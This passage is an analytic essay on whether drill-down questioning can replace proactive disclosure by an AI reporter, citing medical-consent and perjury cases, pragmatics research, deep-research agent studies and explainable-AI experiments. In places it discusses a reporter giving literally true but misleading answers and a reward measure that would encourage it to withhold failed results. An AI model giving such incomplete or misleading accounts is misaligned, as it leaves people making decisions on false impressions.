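Courts have had to decide what happens when the person with most of the information waits to be asked. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk. During the birth her son's shoulders became stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities that a caesarean section would have prevented.

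Montgomery had told the obstetrician more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician said Montgomery had not asked "specifically about exact risks", and would have been told about shoulder dystocia if she had. The Scottish courts accepted this defence. They relied on a 1985 case, *Sidaway*, in which one judge said a doctor must answer a patient's specific questions truthfully and as fully as the patient requires. A doctor's duty to volunteer information depended mostly on what other responsible doctors would have volunteered.

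That arrangement closely resembles drill-down access with an honest reporter. Montgomery could have got a true and complete answer to any question she thought to ask. She was better prepared to ask than most patients, because she had a degree in molecular biology, had worked for a pharmaceutical company and had two close relatives who were family doctors.

The UK Supreme Court ruled in her favour. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the judges Kerr and Reed (2015) called the importance that *Sidaway* gave to a patient's failure to ask "profoundly unsatisfactory". They agreed with an earlier judge that it was unrealistic to expect questions from a patient "who may not know that there is anything to ask about". Patients who already know about a risk can easily ask about it and so oblige the doctor to explain, but those who most need the information don't know enough to ask and can only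 express a general anxiety.

They added that a rule that depends on specific questions forces courts to draw very fine distinctions between asking about a risk and voicing a worry about it. They also said the rule ignores how patients behave, since most feel at least somewhat intimidated by doctors. A machine might intimidate people less, but it could easily make the same distinction. If a reader said "I'm a bit worried about valve 800", a program that only looks up results would return nothing, because the reader hasn't requested a particular entry in the record.

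The court replaced the old rule with a duty to take reasonable care that patients know the material risks of a treatment and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The judges cited an Australian case about an operation that carried a risk of blindness in one eye. The patient was already blind in the other eye, so the risk mattered far more to her than to most people.

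So the court moved the burden from the patient to the doctor, but only by requiring the doctor to consider the patient's circumstances. Kerr and Reed held that a percentage alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because that also depends on factors such as the alternatives and how the harm would affect the patient's life. They also held that "bombarding" patients with technical information they can't grasp does not fulfil the duty, so doctors can't simply tell patients everything and have to choose what to tell each one.

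The case also shows that someone who understands the reader may still leave out what the reader would want to know. The obstetrician testified that if she had mentioned shoulder dystocia, Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean section. She correctly predicted which fact would change her patient's decision, and left it out because she thought the likely decision was a bad one. She thought the risk that mattered was serious harm to the baby, which was well below 1%. The court considered shoulder dystocia itself, an emergency with a risk of around 10%, important to the mother.

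*Montgomery* is a ruling about what doctors owe their patients, so it can't establish how well software would serve its readers. A doctor can talk to each patient and observe how they react, while a machine's report may go to thousands of readers it has no contact with. But the objections to making the patient ask apply wherever one side holds the record and the other doesn't know what is in it.

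### Asking "What else should I know?"

The natural reply is that an operator who hasn't thought of the sensor can still ask, "What else should I know?"

Everyone can ask this question in the same words, so it tells the reporter nothing about the person asking. If the manager, the engineer and the operator at valve 800 each send it as their first message, the reporter has no basis for giving them different replies, so the reply is another one-shot report.

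The reporter again has to choose what to include. Suppose the log shows that during the inspection a technician changed two batteries, the robots could not enter one corridor, a software update restarted the system and the sensor broke. The batteries matter to whoever schedules the robots, and the corridor matters to a safety inspector. Only the sensor matters to the operator at valve 800. To put the sensor first, the reporter has to know what the operator is about to do, and letting the operator ask questions was supposed to make that unnecessary.

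The open-ended question works better later in a conversation. After three questions about valve 800, the reporter can guess that the operator depends on that valve, look for log entries that affect its result, and mention the new sensor. Even without this clue, a sensible reporter would probably mention a change that affected half of all the results. But when a fact matters a great deal to very few readers, a reporter that leaves it out of a general summary will tend to leave it out of a general answer too, unless the conversation points to it.

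The operator could also ask a more informative question: "I'm about to open the line through valve 800, which can tolerate a leak of 5 millilitres a minute. Does anything in the record suggest that I shouldn't?" This is much more likely to bring up the sensor, because the operator has stated the decision and the limit that matters. But it works by telling the reporter the operator's goal, so the reporter still needs that goal. Providing it this way may be an excellent use of drill-down access, and often easier than having designers guess the goal in advance.

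People may not volunteer so much. *Investigating the Anomalous States of Knowledge Hypothesis in a Real-Life Problem Situation* (2005) describes an older account by Taylor, in which people who approach a librarian or a search system reword what they need into terms they think the system can process. An operator who types "valve 800 status" has done this and left out the part about opening the line.

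The reply "nothing else" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the record contains nothing else important, or that the reporter found several other things and judged that this reader would not care about them. The operator can ask what the reporter considered and rejected, but a full answer is a long list, and to shorten it the reporter must again choose what to leave out.

What the reporter says first also influences what readers ask. An operator who reads "99% of valves pass" is likely to ask which ones failed. An operator who reads "1,014 of 1,024 valves passed, using two different sensors" is likely to ask whether the sensors measured the same thing. Both sentences are true and short, but only the second would have led the operator at valve 800 to the right entry.

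Miyake and Norman suspected that something similar had happened with their manuals. The easy manual began with concrete examples, which gave novices something to build on. The hard manual began with abstract concepts, and they thought its concrete details came too late to help novices. The two manuals also differed in vocabulary and in how many commands they taught, so the study can't isolate the effect of the order.

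The disclosure model suggests that a first summary may not need to reveal much. In Li and Schipper's game, any message that mentions the feature makes the buyer aware of it, even if the seller does not reveal whether the product has it. The buyer can then be suspicious if the seller stays silent about it. A summary that lists the kinds of information in the record could do the same for the operator, who could then ask about whatever seemed relevant. McNamara and colleagues propose a similar remedy for knowledge graphs: showing visitors what the data covers before they have to ask anything.

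Someone still has to decide how specific the list should be. The heading "equipment changes" covers the sensor, the batteries and every new wheel on every robot. An operator who reads it may not realise that any of these could change what "pass" means. "Sensor replaced after valve 512" makes that possibility much clearer, but to include it in a short list, the reporter must judge it more important than the log entries left out.

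## The view that a good answer still depends on why the question was asked

A reader who knows what to ask about can still get a true answer that leads to the wrong decision. Suppose the plant's robots now test every valve twice, once at normal pressure and once at high pressure. The main results table lists a valve as "passed" if it held at normal pressure, and a separate table lists the high-pressure results. A technician has repaired valve 613, which now passes at normal pressure but fails at high pressure. An operator asks, "Did valve 613 pass?" The reporter checks the main table and answers "yes".

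That answer is enough for an operator who will run the line at normal pressure. But if another operator opens the line at high pressure, the valve fails. Both operators typed the same words, and both got a literally true reply from the reporter.

This suggests a position between the two earlier views. Once a reader asks a question, the reporter needs to know much less about the reader, but still needs some idea of why they are asking.

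### What the words of a question leave open

Van Rooy (2003) argued in *Questioning to resolve decision problems* that whether an answer is good enough depends on the decision facing the person who asked. This contrasts with a well-known theory in linguistics, in which a question's words determine its complete answer. Under that theory, the complete answer to "Who is sick?" names everyone who is sick.

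Someone who asks where to buy an Italian newspaper usually needs the name of one shop, but a distributor might need the names of all of them. In another of van Rooy's examples, a flight attendant asks Jill, who is about to step off a plane, whether she knows where she is. Jill answers "Helsinki", and the attendant is satisfied. If a taxi driver asks her the same question as she gets out of the taxi, the same answer suggests that she is lost.

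Van Rooy used decision theory to make this precise. A person's decision problem consists of the actions they are considering, the probability they give to each possible state of the world, and how well each action would turn out in each state. An answer resolves the problem if one action is at least as good as every other in all the states the answer leaves possible.

By this definition, "yes" resolves the decision of the operator who will run the line at normal pressure, because opening the line is best whatever the high-pressure result. It does not resolve the other operator's decision, because opening the line is best if valve 613 also passed at high pressure, and holding it is best if the valve failed that test.

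The same theory can be used to calculate the value of the missing result. Suppose opening the line is worth 1 if the valve holds and −4 if it fails, and keeping the line shut is worth 0. Suppose also that one in ten of the valves that pass at normal pressure fail at high pressure. An operator who plans to use high pressure and has only the "yes" expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 from opening the line, and so opens it. With the high-pressure result, the operator would open the line nine times in ten and otherwise keep it shut, for an average of 0.9. The result is therefore worth 0.4 on average to this operator, and nothing to an operator who will use normal pressure.

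Van Rooy discussed two ways of valuing a single fact, which give different results for bad news. The first compares the person's best action after hearing the fact with what they would otherwise have done. On this measure, "valve 613 failed at high pressure" is worth 4, because it saves the operator from losing 4. The second compares how well the person expects to do before and after hearing the fact. On this measure, the same fact is worth −0.5, because the operator expected 0.5 and now expects 0. Van Rooy adopted the second measure because it also assigns value to facts that strengthen a choice someone has already made. A developer who rewarded a reporter on that measure would encourage it not to report failed valves.

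### Answering the purpose behind a question

People often respond to the purpose of a question as well as its words. In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, Clark (1979) reported five experiments in which a caller phoned a total of 950 local merchants and asked ordinary questions.

In one experiment, a caller asked 100 liquor merchants whether a fifth of a gallon of Jim Beam bourbon cost more than $5. Almost every shop charged between $5.59 and $5.79, so the correct answer was yes. The caller began half the calls with "I want to buy some bourbon" and half with "I've got $5 to spend". After the first opening, 48% of merchants gave the price without saying yes or no. After the second, 32% did, and more merchants answered yes or no.

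The effect was modest. About two-thirds of each group mentioned the price somewhere in their reply, so the stated purpose mainly changed how seriously the merchants took the literal question. (The published percentages for the second group also add up to 102%, which suggests that Clark counted one of the 50 merchants twice.)

Another experiment tested whether people could work out the purpose from the wording alone. The caller asked 200 restaurateurs about credit cards, when five cards were in use around Palo Alto. The table covers the restaurants that could truthfully answer "yes".

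| Question | Restaurants | Said only "yes" | Also or instead said which cards they took |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do you accept Master Charge cards? | 32 | 94% | 6% |
| Do you accept American Express cards? | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Do you accept credit cards? | 45 | 44% | 54% |
| Do you accept any kinds of credit cards? | 39 | 10% | 89% |

Clark's explanation was that a caller who names one card probably carries that card and needs only a yes. A caller who asks about "any kinds" probably carries several cards but not all five, and needs to check them against a list.

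He also pointed out that a bare "yes" to "Do you accept credit cards?" would mislead the caller if the restaurant took only one, because the caller would assume it took all the major ones. In reply to the two general questions, every restaurant that accepted only one card named it, compared with 60% of those that accepted all five. The reporter made no such correction when it answered "yes" about valve 613.

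The restaurateurs could do this because they already knew which cards existed, which were common and why someone might ring a restaurant to ask. The reporter would need similar background knowledge about the plant, including that some lines run at high pressure and that operators tend to check a valve just before opening a line.

### Working backwards from the question to the goal

Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues modeled this kind of reasoning mathematically in *Why do you ask?* (2015). Their "explicit" answerer tries to be informative about the question as worded. Their "pragmatic" answerer first uses Bayes' rule to estimate which goals could have led someone to choose that question, based on how common each goal is and how likely a person with that goal would be to ask it. It then picks a reply that serves those goals well on average.

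Suppose half the plant's operators run lines at normal pressure and half at high pressure. Of the normal-pressure operators, 80% would ask "Did valve 613 pass?" Only 10% of the high-pressure operators would, because most of them would mention high pressure. The chance that someone who asks this question will use normal pressure is therefore 80/(80 + 10), or about 0.89.

That leaves one asker in nine who needs the high-pressure result. The reporter could reply, "Yes at normal pressure, but it failed at high pressure." The extra words might take a little of each reader's attention, but they are worth including if leaving them out would do a high-pressure operator more than nine times as much harm as reading them does to one reader.

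The question multiplies the odds that the asker will use normal pressure by eight, but the result depends on the starting odds. At a plant where nine operators in ten use high pressure, someone who asks the same question has only a 0.47 chance of using normal pressure. The result also depends on the 80% and 10%. If 60% of high-pressure operators, rather than 10%, would ask the short question, perhaps because they have never heard of the second test, the chance falls from 0.89 to 0.57 even with equal numbers of each kind. The reporter can't get any of these figures from the question, because they are facts about the readers.

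Hawkins and colleagues had to supply such figures themselves when they applied the model to Clark's bourbon calls. They assumed a 40% chance that the caller really wanted to know whether the shop took credit cards. For the first opening, they split the remaining 60% evenly between wanting the exact price and wanting to know whether it was above $5. For the second, they split it 1 to 9, and the model's probability of stating the exact price fell from 0.18 to 0.11. That matches the direction of Clark's result, but real merchants gave the price far more often.

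A better test was a guessing game with 125 online participants, 11 of whom the researchers excluded because they found the task confusing. Four gates hid a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale. The questioner wanted to find one of them but could ask only about a "dalmatian", "dog", "pet" or "animal", and the answerer would then open one gate. Asked about a "dog", answerers strongly preferred to show the poodle, although the dalmatian is just as much a dog. A questioner who wanted the dalmatian could have asked for it by name. The pragmatic model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the explicit model.

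This reasoning works in the game because both players have the same list of possible questions. It can backfire at the plant, where a reporter using it will conclude that an operator who needed the high-pressure result would have asked for it. An operator who doesn't know about the high-pressure test couldn't have asked, so the reporter would treat the operator's ignorance as evidence that the result is not needed.

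Later work looked at what people volunteer when the literal answer is "no". *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) used stories such as one in which a customer asks for iced tea at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) reports that 52% of people's replies offered the closest substitute, such as the iced coffee. Another 18% offered something similar but less suitable, 20% offered nothing, 10% listed everything, and almost none offered just the Chardonnay.

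People seem to consider what the customer wants when they choose which item to name, not just which item is most similar. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 50 people to explain why a reply of this kind was reasonable, 43% of the explanations mentioned the customer's goals or preferences, another 20% mentioned features that mattered for those goals, and 21% mentioned only general similarity. A further experiment, recorded by Linglib, an online library of formal linguistic models, provides stronger evidence. It used 12 pairs of stories that kept the question and the available items the same but changed the situation, and people tended to offer whichever item suited the situation.

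A machine might be able to supply some of this background knowledge itself. Tsvilodub and colleagues handed parts of the calculation to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. Language models did well at proposing alternatives and at turning a goal into a score for each option, but had more trouble judging whether an answer was true. Newer models may be better at both. But a reporter that misreads the record is of little use, even if it guesses well what an operator wants.

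### Literally true answers and pointed questions

People sometimes use true answers to mislead deliberately. Potts (2007), in *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, borrows an example in which someone who has lost a wallet asks another person whether they know where it is. The other person replies, "I saw it on the kitchen table earlier." That would normally be helpful, but the person replying has since pocketed the wallet.

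American perjury law largely leaves the questioner to deal with such replies. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Switzerland. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction for perjury. It held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness intends it to mislead, and that the lawyer should have spotted the evasion and pressed him.

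The lawyer could have noticed that he had asked about Bronston and been told about the company. But the operator who asks whether valve 613 passed gets a direct "yes", which gives no reason to ask a second question. The ruling also concerns criminal conviction, which calls for a narrower rule than the duty to inform patients in *Montgomery*. A reporter could satisfy the *Bronston* rule in every answer and still disclose much less than *Montgomery* requires of doctors.

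Experiments on negotiation suggest that direct questions help to uncover the truth but do not guarantee it. In *Curtailing Deception*, Schweitzer and Croson (1999) found that negotiators were less likely to stay silent about an unfavourable fact when asked about it directly, but some lied instead. In *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, Minson and colleagues (2018) found that questions that presumed there was a problem drew more honest answers than questions that presumed there was none or did not mention problems.

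These experiments apply only loosely to a machine with no reason to hide a fault. Developers could also penalise false answers, which would discourage lies but not the "yes" about valve 613. Pointed questions also require knowledge, because an operator would ask "What went wrong with valve 613 at high pressure?" only if they already suspected that something had.

### What research agents do when details are missing

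A system that can't tell what the reader wants could ask, or state an assumption and answer on that basis. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues reported how often deep research agents do either. These agents run many searches and then write a long report with citations.

In a study of what people leave out of their questions, three junior researchers used one agent for their own work over two weeks and reworded any question that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. Of these 176 first attempts, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Some lacked more than one.

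Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets. They gave the shortened questions to three agents and scored the answers against the original questions. In 46.7% to 97.4% of runs, depending on the agent, the test set and the missing detail, the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. They asked for clarification in 0% to 18.1% of runs. The table shows the range across the test sets when the researchers removed all three kinds of detail.

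| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and answered | Answered with no sign of recognising the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

With all these details missing, average scores fell by between 26% and 65%. The agents' citations did not become significantly less accurate, so a user who checked the sources would have found little wrong. In one example, the full question was about using an inhaled drug to manage bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

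In three of the four conditions, scores fell further for agents that stated their assumptions than for agents that showed no sign of recognising the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents stated assumptions mostly when the user's intent was harder to guess. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about whether stating assumptions helps. Stating an assumption also gives the user a chance to spot a mistake, and the scores did not measure that benefit.

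The test was demanding in one respect, because the agents' instructions did not mention that a question might be incomplete. Asking for the missing detail would not always have helped. When the researchers removed the severity of a skin disease from a question about its treatment, the agent covered the severe form anyway and kept a perfect score. The researchers also tested only agents whose searches they could inspect, which excluded closed commercial products.

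When details of scope or terminology were missing, fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question. More were absent from the question, the earlier searches and the documents the agents had found. Wen and colleagues attribute these terms to what the models had learned in training.

### Choosing the training questions

If a reporter relies on its training to answer a vague question, whoever chose the training examples has already made a guess about its readers.

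Suppose developers train the reporter on simulated operators who ask "Did valve 613 pass?" A bare "yes" scores 1 with an operator who will use normal pressure and 0 with one who will use high pressure. A reply that gives both results takes longer to read, so it scores 0.8 with either. The bare "yes" has the higher average score if fewer than 20% of the simulated operators use high pressure. With the same record, the reporter therefore learns to say "yes" if the developers set that share at 10%, and to give both results if they set it at 30%.

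If the developers instead compared each reply with the record and ignored the operator's purpose, as the earlier proposal for training honest reporters suggested, "yes" would get full marks every time. That rule still depends on a guess about the reader's goal, because it assumes that readers want only what their words literally ask for. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (2026) makes the same simplifying assumption in measuring an answer's relevance, and acknowledges that real askers may have broader goals.

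Developers also have to choose which subjects the training questions cover. A reporter trained almost entirely on questions about valve results may do badly on questions about sensors. This problem is smaller for a program that only looks up entries, because it needs no training questions, but someone still has to decide which tables it can search.

Supporters of drill-down access can accept all of this and still argue that developers can guess readers' needs much less accurately when writing a broad set of questions than when designing a single report. A report with room for ten facts leaves out the eleventh, so its designers have to rank the facts correctly. A training set can include questions about all eleven. If the developers expect 1% of questions to be about high pressure and the true figure is 10%, a set of 100,000 questions still contains 1,000 examples, which may well be enough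 for the reporter to learn to answer them. The developers also don't have to guess which valve readers will ask about, because they can draw valve numbers at random and expect the skill of looking up a result to carry over to the rest.

The reply is convincing when developers have misjudged how common a goal is, but weaker when they never thought of the goal, because even a very large training set may then contain no questions about it.

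## Whether people understand a model better when they can question it

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to their users, have measured what people learn by asking questions. They usually compare a static explanation, which users can only read, with a conversational one, in which users ask questions in turns, either choosing them from a list or typing them freely.

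In these experiments, people try to understand a trained model instead of a record of past events, which makes their understanding easier to test. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new case, so researchers can count correct predictions instead of relying on how well people think they understand it.

### The same explanations as a report and as a menu

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, gave two groups of people the same explanations of a model in different forms. The model predicted, from details such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group got the explanations all at once in a written report, while the other picked questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window.

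All participants first guessed the incomes of ten people without help, which measured their intuition. They then studied ten cases that the researchers had made by altering the first ten. For each case, they made a guess, saw the model's prediction and the explanations, and then predicted the model's output for a slightly different version, with the differences highlighted. Finally, they returned to the original ten people and predicted the model's output for each, without explanations.

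The analysis covered 54 people who had the report and 53 who chose questions. The two groups had similar intuition scores, but the group that chose questions scored higher on the final test (p = 0.004). Based on the test statistic, a randomly picked person who chose questions would outscore a randomly picked person who had the report about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. With no advantage, the figure would be 50%.

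The published p-values match one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.007, so the result does not depend on that choice.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model or in how confident they were. A developer who only asked users for ratings would have missed the benefit. The groups also did about equally well on the tests straight after each explanation. Those tests may have been too easy to show a difference, since people had just studied a nearly identical case and could see what had changed.

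### What the menu did for the people who used it

The people who asked questions did not have to think of any. They chose from a fixed menu, which covered:

- which attributes had the most influence on the prediction
- which had the least
- how strongly each attribute counted
- what would have to change to switch the prediction
- how much could change without switching it
- what would happen if one chosen attribute changed
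- how the values of one chosen attribute were distributed in the data

Mindlin and colleagues used a menu of questions partly because it ruled out misunderstandings. Typed questions would also have required them to process around 40,000 phrases for each new dataset, though newer language models have probably reduced that work.

As evidence for drill-down access, the experiment supports letting readers choose from a menu of prepared questions, but it does not test whether they can come up with the right question themselves. A menu could have prompted the operator at valve 800 to ask about the sensor, but only if a designer had already realised that the sensor might matter.

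The static report also contained every explanation that the menu offered, arranged by topic in the same order, so misleading omissions can't explain the menu's advantage. The advantage may have come from reading one answer at a time, for example, or from having to decide what to look at next. A short report that leaves facts out might do worse than this one, but Mindlin and colleagues did not test one.

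The researchers had also made the task easier after a trial with 80 computer science students. The trial used medical data about diabetes, and some students looked up the terms online or guessed. They also struggled to remember numerical thresholds. The main study used familiar attributes, mostly categories rather than numbers, and test cases that closely resembled the ones people had studied. An engineer reading an unfamiliar log would have none of these advantages.

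### Who dropped out of the results

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and excluded 93 of them. They excluded people who did not finish the study, passed no attention checks or rushed. They also excluded people who justified their final answers by "work-life balance", an attribute that the researchers had filled with random values and that did not affect the model's predictions.

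Strict checks are common in paid online studies, where some people click through as fast as they can. But the last rule may have favoured the group that chose questions. Everyone with the written report could read that work-life balance was the least important attribute. People with the menu learned this only if they asked which attribute was least important or how strongly each one counted. Someone who never asked, and so kept relying on a meaningless attribute, would be a clear example of a reader who did not know what to ask, but the rule would remove that person from the results.

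If the researchers split the 200 people evenly, the exclusions removed similar numbers from the two groups, 46 from one and 47 from the other. They could still have removed different kinds of people from each group, and the paper does not report how many people each rule removed. An analysis of everyone who finished the study would help settle this.

### Starting with an overview

Mindlin and colleagues' preprint of the same study compared 15 menu users whose understanding had improved a lot with 15 whose understanding had not. Those who improved tended to begin by asking which attributes had the most influence, and then asked what would happen if particular attributes changed. The others more often went straight to the "what if" questions and ended their conversations sooner.

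The published version instead compared the people with the highest and lowest final scores, and found the same pattern. This pattern fits Shneiderman's advice to give an overview first and details on demand.

Patience might also explain this result. The question about the most influential attributes was first on the menu, so anyone who worked patiently through the list would have started there, and patient people might have done better whatever order they used. Researchers would have to assign the order at random to find out whether the order itself helps.

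The evidence about particular questions is also unsettled. The published paper reports a fairly strong correlation (0.51) between final scores and questions about single attributes, but the preprint reports no significant one. The published version grouped two types of question together, which may explain the difference, but a result that appears only after regrouping needs to be replicated.

Both the strongest and the weakest users rated the "what if" answers as the least useful, although the strongest users had asked for them much more often than the weakest. If developers had removed these answers because of their low ratings, users might have lost the type of answer that helped most.

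### The cost in time

An earlier experiment let people change an algorithm's inputs instead of choosing questions. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, gave 199 people an explanation of a university admissions algorithm. Some could alter an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others had a static explanation. Those with the interactive version understood the algorithm better but took longer.

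Mindlin and colleagues criticised this experiment for not measuring what people would have guessed before they saw any explanation. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how much any one group learned. The omission matters less when comparing groups, since random assignment should even out differences in intuition.

The extra time makes it unclear whether people understood more because they could try things out or because they spent longer thinking about the algorithm. If time explains the difference, asking readers of a static explanation to spend longer on it might work as well. Mindlin and colleagues' study doesn't rule this out either, because it reports a median time of 26 minutes for the whole study but no separate times for the two groups.

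At the plant, the extra time spent questioning the model might matter more than what people learn from it. A manager who reviews the robots every week could reasonably spend an extra ten minutes learning how they classify valves, but an operator who needs one result does not need to understand the classifier.

### Turning a typed question into a computation

TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets people type questions about a model. If the model predicts diabetes from medical measurements, a user might ask "What if the glucose was 50?", an example question from *SimXAI* (2026). A language model first translates the question into a command in a small formal language, roughly "take this patient, set glucose to 50, predict". A program then changes the glucose value in a copy of the patient's data, runs the diabetes model again and puts the result into a prepared sentence.

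If the user asks "Why?", the system runs a different command, which estimates how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. If the user then types "What if it was 105?", the system must infer from the conversation that "it" means glucose.

In this design, the language model interprets the question. The answer comes from running the diabetes model, so the language model does not make it up. But if the language model translates the question wrongly, the program will correctly answer a question the user did not ask. The program can also carry out only the kinds of command its designers included.

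According to Mindlin and colleagues, the original evaluation of TalkToModel showed that people preferred the chat to a dashboard but did not rigorously test whether the chat improved their understanding. *SimXAI* later replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel and compared the new version with the old one. Across 30 completed sessions, people with the new version answered more questions about the explanations correctly and reached correct answers faster and in fewer steps. They also rated its communication as clearer (4.60 versus 3.33).

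So two systems can give access to the same model and still differ in how well they help people understand it. The comparison does not show that either version is better than a written report, because both groups had a conversation.

### Two experiments from 2026

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) is closer to a repeat of the 2024 comparison, and its preliminary results are less encouraging. It compared a chat assistant based on a language model with a static set of questions and answers. People who used the chat assistant correctly answered 50% of multiple-choice questions about the model being explained, compared with 47% for people who used the static version. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.63). Guessing would have given 20%.

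The paper concludes that a much larger sample would probably not change the result substantially, which seems too confident. The details of the statistical test suggest that the experiment had only about 40 participants. Given the published averages, the chat's effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 percentage points worse to 15 points better. An experiment of this size would miss an advantage as large as the one in 2024 more than half the time.

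The result is still evidence against a very large benefit from free conversation. The static version also sorted the material into questions and answers, so its readers may have got some of the help that the menu provided in the earlier study. If that explains the small difference, a well-organised page might give readers much of the benefit of a chat assistant.

A second experiment tested whether people read too much into explanations. A chart can show which attributes counted most towards one prediction without showing how changing one of them would affect the prediction. "What would happen if this person were older?" is then an out-of-scope question, meaning one that the displayed explanation cannot answer. People may answer it from the chart anyway and get it wrong.

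*Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested people on questions an explanation could answer and on questions outside its scope. It compared a baseline, a version that disclosed the explanation's scope, and a conversational guide. Disclosing the scope and adding the guide both improved overall accuracy, and the guide improved it most. Because the guide was designed to correct misreadings, the improvement cannot be credited to the users' questions alone.

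### Free conversation with an expert

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) let people ask anything they liked. They first showed 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore static explanations of programs that label images. Half then spent about 15 minutes in a text conversation with a human expert, whom they believed to be a chatbot. The other half spent 15 minutes reading the explanations on their own, so extra time could not explain any advantage of the conversations.

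To test understanding, the researchers used three image classifiers with accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. They chose five pictures that all three labelled the same way, so the labels did not show which classifier was best. Participants saw which parts of each picture had influenced each classifier and had to choose which classifier would be most accurate on new pictures. In one example, the best classifier had used both the head and the body of a Siamese cat, while another had relied partly on the background.

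Half of each group saw explanations from LIME, which alters parts of an input, measures how the output changes, and outlines the influential regions. The other half saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses the classifier's internal calculations to colour the regions that mattered. With LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 38% to 53% after a conversation and from 37% to 40% after reading. With Grad-CAM, it rose from 82% to 92% after a conversation and fell from 81% to 79% after reading.

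The differences were statistically significant, but the test had only five questions, so a rise of 15 percentage points means people got about 0.75 more questions right on average.

The test is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation. Before any conversation, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps chose correctly 82% of the time, although they rated their own understanding at only 4.17 out of 7. They may have picked the heatmap that best covered the animal without understanding how the program had produced it.

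The conversations also gave people more information than the reading did. The expert could explain what a neural network is or how LIME works, while the readers had only the material on the page. Mindlin and colleagues kept the information the same and changed how people got it. Zhang and colleagues tested the combined effect of asking questions and having an expert answer them. That combination may be closer to what designers hope to build, but the result does not show how much the questions contributed.

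### Questions that the experts did not expect

The conversations show more about what readers want to know. Zhang and colleagues sorted the participants' 397 questions by subject. Only 16 were about how to read the pictures, while 85 were about basic ideas in machine learning, 95 were about what explanation methods are, and 91 were about how those methods work. The researchers often found they could not have anticipated what people asked.

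Several participants thought a heatmap recorded the temperature of the objects in the picture. They wondered how a photograph could show an animal's heat, and one asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" Others confused the classifier with the program that explained it. An expert writing a one-shot report would probably not have thought to mention that heatmaps do not show temperature.

This is some of the best evidence for follow-up questions. It also weakens the objection that people cannot ask about what they do not know is missing, because these participants' questions revealed a mistake they had not noticed. This helps only if the answerer recognises the false belief behind a question and corrects it.

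The operator at valve 800 is in a more difficult position, because a question such as "Did it pass?" does not reveal any false belief. An expert might guess that the operator assumes all the sensors were equally sensitive, but nothing in the question indicates this.

### Replacing the expert with a machine

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the expert's role. They had LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes both images and text, generate practice conversations about explanations. A second program removed answers it classified as false, and the researchers trained the model on the rest. They repeated this process five times to produce a system named EMCEE.

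They then ran the same kind of test with 60 people who were not AI experts. A third talked to EMCEE, a third to the original LLaVA-1.5, and a third read for 15 minutes. The table shows the share of correct choices before and after, for four methods of explanation. All four, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, estimate which parts of the input influenced the output.

| Explanation method | Reading alone | Talking to LLaVA-1.5 | Talking to EMCEE |
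|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIME | 36% → 32% | 36% → 44% | 36% → 52% |
| Grad-CAM | 80% → 84% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 92% |
| Integrated Gradients | 20% → 24% | 24% → 28% | 20% → 44% |
| SHAP | 44% → 48% | 48% → 60% | 48% → 80% |

Averaged across the four methods, scores rose by 2 percentage points after reading, 8 after talking to LLaVA-1.5 and 21 after talking to EMCEE. A 21-point gain is about one more correct choice out of five. Each combination of method and condition covers only five people, so the differences between methods mean little. EMCEE's advantage is more convincing because scores rose most with EMCEE for all four methods.

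The comparison between the two chatbots also suggests that being able to ask questions is not enough. Both groups could ask whatever they wanted, but the group using EMCEE gained much more. Annotators checked 30 answers from each system and judged about 83% of EMCEE's to be factually correct, compared with 72% of LLaVA-1.5's. EMCEE users' scores improved even though about one answer in six was wrong, perhaps because the test depended on only a few basic ideas.

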